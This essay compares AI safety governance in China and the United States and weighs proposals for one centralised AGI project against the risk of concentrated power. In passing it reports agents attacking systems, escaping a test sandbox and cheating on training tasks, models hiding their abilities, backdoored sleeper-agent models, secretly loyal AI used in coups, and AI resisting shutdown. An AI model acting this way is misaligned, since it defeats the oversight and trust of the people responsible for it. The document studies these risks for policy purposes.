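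More recent evidence comes from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tests Western as well as Chinese models. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the platform's risk indices rose severalfold, and several models crossed a key threshold. Companies have taken some precautions. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, and DeepSeek has worked on stopping agents from cheating on the tasks used to train them.

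Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and test them. Outsiders don't have this kind of access to the leading American models. Hugging Face used one of the Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. TC260's framework acknowledges both problems. Published weights also don't show what happened inside a company before release, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

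In August 2026, researchers disclosed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Foreigners could discover the behaviour because they had the model, but they would not have had that opportunity if it had happened inside Moonshot.

### China and the United States on the same points

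| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Registration before public release; no special duties on catastrophic risk | No broad federal law; California requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk |
| Enforcement | Regulators can keep a service off the market; fines for serious cybersecurity violations reach 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million | State attorneys general can sue; fines in California reach $1 million per violation |
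| Disclosure of incidents | To the authorities within hours; no general duty to inform the public | To California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; public summaries from 2027 |
| State funding of safety research | State-backed laboratories and universities; no published total | Federal grants and a testing centre; no published total |

China's greatest advantage is that its regulators can act before a product reaches the public, as they did in 2023. They also act afterwards, and in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse they dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. Mondaq describes a case in which the police penalised a supplier of AI training data for processing people's facial data without first assessing the risks. These examples show that the state is active, but they concern content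 and privacy, and are little evidence of how carefully laboratories test their most capable models.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework, Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator says China urgently needs to fill gaps in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in shared software and of the strength of safeguards. The framework combines companies' self-assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. A state research institute also runs safety evaluations, but it invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so the least careful can stay away.

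China's reporting deadlines are much tighter than California's, so a Chinese regulator may know more than an American one within four hours. Companies also face heavier penalties if they hide or falsify a report and serious harm follows. However, the duty to report covers cybersecurity incidents, which might not include a model hiding its abilities during a test. The larger difference is that the Chinese public learns only what the regulator decides to release. In the United States, a senator, a newspaper and outside researchers all added to OpenAI's account of its agents' attacks.

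US and Chinese funding for AI safety can't be compared fairly. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023, part of it from private donors. That is a tiny fraction of the spending Jones's model would justify. Chinese public money supports the Shanghai laboratory's safety work, but the laboratory's budget doesn't separate spending on safety from spending on making models more capable.

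### The dialogue with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, after two years in which their governments held no direct talks on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces a shift in the American position to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of keeping such models away from "nonstate actors". That goal suits any government, whether or not it is elected.

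In September the presidents agreed on the details of a "super intelligence" dialogue. The White House promised a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the two countries would also have a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Bessent later said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

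In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on safety and argues for stronger export controls to pressure it. A former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalls that China was cool to earlier American proposals but warmed to them when it saw that the world expected leadership and that talking had little downside. Talks can be useful even if the motive is that modest. A channel for reporting incidents can help if each government would rather warn the other than have it mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack.

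The channel still relies on each government to report honestly. Lying about a cross-border attack is risky, because the victim may detect the intrusion without being told. A near miss inside a laboratory is easier to hide, especially in China, where a reporter or whistleblower is less likely to reveal it.

### Earlier rules or tighter political control

Supporters of China's approach can point out that China had binding rules for chatbots while American companies were still promising to regulate themselves. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first in the world. During the same period, the US federal government was trying to override state AI laws. China's national government has been firmer than the US federal government in what it has required of AI companies.

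China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks about catastrophic risk but argues that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of what the state calls safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Censoring a chatbot so that it won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre makes it safe for the Party but does nothing to protect anyone from a catastrophe, and it occupies engineers who could have been testing for catastrophic risks.

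Each view is right about some of China's rules. The controls on fraud, children's chatbots and hacking probably do protect the public, because the regime has no reason to want those harms. The controls on political content protect the regime at the public's expense. China has described the danger that matters most here better than most governments have, but it has attached no specific legal duty to it. California has imposed such duties, although they mostly concern disclosure.

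In the forum debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to learn about "warning shots", minor accidents that could alert people to a greater danger. Another replies that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, so China and the United States are equally opaque. The reply is fair about what companies volunteer, but it overlooks what other people can extract from them. OpenAI did not volunteer most of the information that embarrassed it in 2026.

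Another participant asks whether China has bodies like METR, detailed safety plans from its laboratories, or employees who resign in protest. The Shanghai framework and Concordia AI's testing partly answer the first two questions. Resignations are a harder test because they depend on freedom of speech. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. China's foreign ministry cited such American warnings as a reason for stronger safeguards. A Chinese employee who made the same accusation against a national champion would take a much greater personal risk, so silence from staff at Chinese laboratories is poor evidence that they are content.

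Some participants favour China for a different reason, expecting it to share the wealth from advanced AI more equally. Others reply that Xi opposes generous welfare and that American voters could change their government's policy within a few years. This dispute is about who would benefit from AI that already works safely, so it doesn't help determine which country is more likely to prevent an accident.

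### What one country can show

China's record shows that a government without competitive elections doesn't necessarily ignore AI safety. But the record is too short and too hard to check to show that AI safety is possible without accountable government. China's chatbot rules are three years old, and outsiders can't see most of what happens in its laboratories.

China is also not typical of unelected governments. Few others have comparable scientific expertise, a large technical bureaucracy or a substantial AI industry to regulate, and a personalist regime might copy China's censorship without its standards committees. American export controls have also limited Chinese developers' computing power. If these developers have taken fewer risks with frontier models, a shortage of chips could explain that just as well as good government could.

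The comparison depends just as much on which democracy is chosen. China looks strict next to the US federal government. But since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and China has no binding equivalent. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, concentrates on ten sensitive uses, including healthcare, hiring and nuclear power. Democracies differ so much that the gap between US and Chinese rules could reflect American politics more than the effect of elections.

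China's response to a serious accident in one of its AI laboratories would be more informative than another safety framework. If Beijing announced the accident promptly, let independent investigators in and published what they found, that would be real evidence against the claim that only accountable governments bring dangers to light. If foreign victims or researchers had to reveal it first, the case for accountability would be stronger.

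## One central AI project and the loss of accountability

Some proposals for making AI safer would put all advanced development into one project, run by an elected government or an alliance of them. Such a project could end accountable government without a revolution or the abolition of elections. If it built AI far more capable than anyone else's, its leaders could become powerful enough to ignore voters, courts and legislators.

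### Merging the Western developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considers whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one. It examines how a merger would affect the race to build AGI, the theft of model weights and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the commercial race between Western companies. That gain may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies if they stayed separate, and competition does some good. Companies look for faults in their competitors' models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and make safer products for customers who can tell the difference.

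The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling the computing power of every Western AI company, a single project might get so far ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches human abilities and AI that far exceeds them. But China might respond by merging its own AI companies. A large government programme might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause, even with a large lead.

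A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft of its model weights and more money for security. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

The effect on the concentration of power is clearer. When there are several projects, a company's competitors have the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their models, which spreads powerful AI through the economy, whereas a monopoly can keep its best model to itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than each of several companies could, because the companies would have to share the president's attention.

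Safeguards could limit a single project, for instance by having it only train and test models, which private companies would then adapt and sell access to. But companies sell to the public because they would otherwise go out of business, while a government monopoly would do so only because of a rule its leaders could later change. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan nearly strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful. Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though they stress this is very uncertain. They also think how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

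Some people want to design a good central project now because they think one is inevitable. Training costs keep rising, the leading company may pull away from the rest, and governments will want control of anything so important to national security. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing law seems to let a government take control of AGI as a military technology, so centralisation might not need a vote in Congress.

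Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs would probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also work through several contractors, as it does for fighter aircraft. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, it could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of somewhat weaker models.

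### Fewer developers and less haste

The best argument for centralising is that each extra developer adds another chance of disaster. In the earlier example, four developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.8 percent. With a single project held to the same standards, the chance would be 2 percent. Even a single project nearly four times as risky as each of the four developers would not increase the overall risk.

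A single project could also slow down more easily, because it would have no Western competitors to persuade. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Once AI systems can do research, developers could put many of them to work on safety before going further.

The gain shrinks if the developers' risks are not independent. If they all rely on the same method of controlling their models and the method is unsound, it will fail for all of them. In the extreme case, where all the developers fail together, the chance of a disaster is 2 percent with either four developers or one. Regulation would also reduce the gain. If it halved each developer's risk to 1 percent and the risks were independent, the combined risk from all four would be 3.9 percent.

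Whether the remaining gain justifies a merger depends on how much the merger raises the risk of dictatorship. If a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as the catastrophe, a merger that cut the risk of catastrophe from 7.8 to 2 percent would be worthwhile if it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than 11.6 percentage points. If regulation had already cut the four companies' combined risk to 3.9 percent, and a self-regulated government project still carried a 2 percent risk, the limit would be just under 4 points.

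Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the danger from misaligned AI outweighs the danger from concentrated power, but they put the risk from misaligned AI at under 10 percent and haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to escape human control could accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still favour a merger. They also assume that regulating several companies is feasible, which is one of the weaker parts of their case because Congress has not yet passed a broad AI law.

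The same trade-off arises with terrorism. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands might make terrorism less likely. But it warns that governments could overcorrect and make way for a totalitarian regime that AI would then keep in power.

### How AI could make a coup easier

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside anyway and voted within three hours to cancel the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said parliament had been able to act partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Although Yoon was an elected president and commanded the army, he still needed many people to obey him.

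AI could remove that need. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025).

- **Replacing people.** A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, but by the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be left to refuse it.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI project could train its models to be secretly loyal to him. The army might test them, find nothing wrong and install them in its robots, which would later turn on the government.
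- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives might have sole use of a model that was better than any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They could use it to build up their power until they were able to seize the rest.

A single project makes secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely, since no competitor would have a similar model or the expertise to expose them. It could also speed up the replacement of soldiers and officials with AI if the project worked closely with the government.

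Nobody has shown that a developer could hide a loyalty this elaborate, but researchers have built simpler versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

A coup of this kind could also end with no human in charge. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made its takeover much easier. So centralising AI to prevent a loss of control could make that loss more likely.

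### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

Governments could also become less accountable without anyone planning a coup. According to von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on the rise and survival of democracy, elites shared power largely because they needed other people, and democracies then lasted partly because they outperformed their rivals. The table shows how AI might change this.

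| What governments needed | How it helped democracy | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | European countries mostly extended the vote to everyone around the time of major wars, partly in return for military service | Drones and robots could do much of the fighting |
| Taxes | Citizens demanded a vote in return for paying for wars | This link may last, unless a few AI companies come to pay most of the tax |
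| Skilled workers | Employers depended on educated workers, who gained bargaining power | AI could do skilled work too |
| Information | Democracies adapted better, while Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy | AI could process it centrally |

In the terms of selectorate theory, automation would shrink the winning coalition. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one could ignore the result more safely, because a strike, tax revolt or mutiny would no longer bring it down. Its citizens might still live well, since rulers can provide services partly to keep themselves in power, as von Knebel says of the Gulf monarchies. But the citizens could have no way to make the state's AI project take fewer risks.

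However, institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one even though oil wealth often props up autocrats. Von Knebel acknowledges that researchers have few cases to learn from because democracy is so recent. He also notes that cheap autonomous weapons might spread power to people outside government, although terrorists could get them too. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

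Costa Rica and Norway are only partly reassuring, because each lost just one reason to depend on its citizens. A government with very advanced AI might be able to do without its workers, officials and police all at once, which neither country could do.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AGI would change the state. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its people to control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order.

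AGI could push a country towards despotism by replacing the judgement of individual officials. A benefits clerk can make an exception, question an order or tell a reporter about it, but software will apply a policy to every case unless its designers have arranged otherwise. As agencies reorganise around this software, the few people who set the rules could make decisions that used to involve thousands. Bullock and colleagues also expect AGI to change how governments hear from citizens, and they propose new forms of public participation to maintain that connection.

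Their warning about weak states counts against simply preferring many developers. If companies and criminal groups had AGI and the government did not, the government might be unable to enforce any law, including laws on AI safety. Earlier technology has both strengthened and weakened governments. In *Future-proofing governance in the age of AGI*, published by the American advocacy group ARI, Bullock points out that computers have made digital surveillance possible and have also given people new tools for undermining governments.

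There is some evidence for both worries in current AI systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems that governments use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China. They expected the features that enable repression to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. Centralised systems under security agencies or the military often had no formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many bodies shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Dividing control over AI therefore protects people only if it is clear what each body is responsible for.

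### AI that obeys its owners

Much safety research aims to make AI do what its operators intend. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues in *Symbiosis, Not Alignment, as the Goal for Liberal Democracies* (2023) that success would create a new danger, because an AI that reliably obeyed a political leader would be like a police force that put the leader's wishes above the law. Rules about how the leader could use the AI would not help much, because it would not resist if the leader broke them.

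Operators could misuse an obedient AI for as long as they had one, whereas the danger of AI with the wrong goals would largely disappear once researchers learned how to prevent it. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that someone would use such an obedient AI to seize permanent control, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent.

Friederich would prefer AGI that respects people's rights but takes orders from no particular person or government. He compares its place in society to that of academia or a constitutional court. His proposal would make AI harder to abuse but also harder to correct. Citizens can amend a constitution and eventually replace the court's judges. They might not be able to correct a very capable AI whose designers had given it slightly wrong goals, because an AI built to resist a president's illegal orders might also resist being shut down.

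As a less drastic option, *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI obey its operators in general but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. But leaders of coups often claim to be acting within the law, as Yoon did, so the AI would need to judge such claims correctly. Its developers would also have to resist pressure to remove the rule. Even if researchers learn to make AI do exactly what it is told, somebody will still have to decide whose instructions it should follow.

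### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Hadshar, considers an extreme case in which AGI rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. The first project to build it might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army of robots and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever governed the project would then in effect govern the world.

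MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have a government in that position than a company, because democratic governments have at least some experience of controlling political power. They also prefer several governments to one, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Under their proposal, the members would be democracies and would agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed number of years. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the model or attack the project.

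This would leave most people in the world without a vote. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that going from one dictator to 100 million voters would increase the diversity of moral views far more than going from a coalition of democracies to the whole world. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the claim that everyone should have a say in risks they share. They also claim only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that such a project would be best overall.

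In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought turns similar ideas into a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members would need the project's permission for any very large training run of their own.

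| Who would hold the shares | Percent |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| Later members and investors | 23 |

Votes would be proportional to shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. The other founders could not pass any decision without the United States.

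The draft has gaps that could matter in a struggle for power. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought all of the last 23 percent and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the need for the founders' consent, which is in the summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty. The list of major decisions also doesn't clearly cover how the project uses its models internally, even though a small group with exclusive access could do a great deal without deploying a model.

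The physical safeguards would be harder to get around because they don't depend on a court to enforce them. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. But splitting the stored weights would do little to control a model that was already running, and the model's operators might use it to disable the switches or to design data centres without any. The partners would have the most influence early on, while the project still needed their chips and machinery.

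The treaty is meant as an interim arrangement. Its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because the United States started with about 61 percent of the votes and gave up its majority under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. But controlling a satellite network didn't enable the United States to dominate its partners. A country that controlled superintelligence would lose far more by giving up its majority, and the other members would have much less power to make it do so.

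Forethought's proposal still tentatively favours an international project, though its author has become more hesitant since first writing it. AI may improve itself less than the proposal assumes, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get developers to build AI that does what they intend. If so, the case for a monopoly is weaker, but the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power remain.

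### Secrecy, auditors and divided control

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to secret AGI development, whoever is in charge. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that it would leave the hardest safety decisions to a small group without help from most of the world's experts, and would let a few executives and officials shape everyone's future before the public knew there was anything to decide. Secrecy similarly kept outsiders from questioning the risks of the Manhattan Project.

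*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the same year, describes how this might happen. A whistleblower reveals that a company's most capable model seems to be working against its developers. The government and the company's leaders form a committee, which decides in private whether to keep using the model. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and humanity dies out. In the other the committee slows down and people survive, but it ends up with enormous power. The story is not evidence, but it is a plausible account of how little influence the public might have over a secret project, even after a leak.

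In *Time* in 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers disclose what their unreleased models can do, which goals and rules they train them to follow, and why they think the models are safe. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers. Developers could publish most of this information without revealing how to build the models. But disclosure has to come early. If a project could automate most of the army, voters need to know while the government still depends on human soldiers, because afterwards they may no longer be able to enforce any limits they demand.

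Outside auditors can check information that is too dangerous to publish, if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An auditor who needs the project's permission may get no more access than the fourth team had.

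A single project would make auditors less independent, because they would have no other client of the same kind. This would add to the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms that a METR employee described to California's senate. A legislature could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditors itself, paying them and guaranteeing their access by law. But auditors can only report what they find, and once the project was powerful, their reports would matter only if the legislature could still cut off its funding or officials would still obey a court order to stop it.

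Divided control could last longer because it doesn't depend on the project's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for the armed forces and other critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single AI with a hidden loyalty could control them all. It also proposes sharing the most capable models with several institutions. If the legislature, the courts and the auditors had AI as good as the president's, they could better detect and resist an attempted coup.

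These protections involve more developers and more copies of a model, which creates more chances of theft or accident. They are also hard to combine with a single project, which leaves the government no independent supplier. Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which several companies continue to develop AI but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Like a single project, that body could slow development at a dangerous moment. It would be less of a threat to elected government, because it could block a powerful model without having one of its own.
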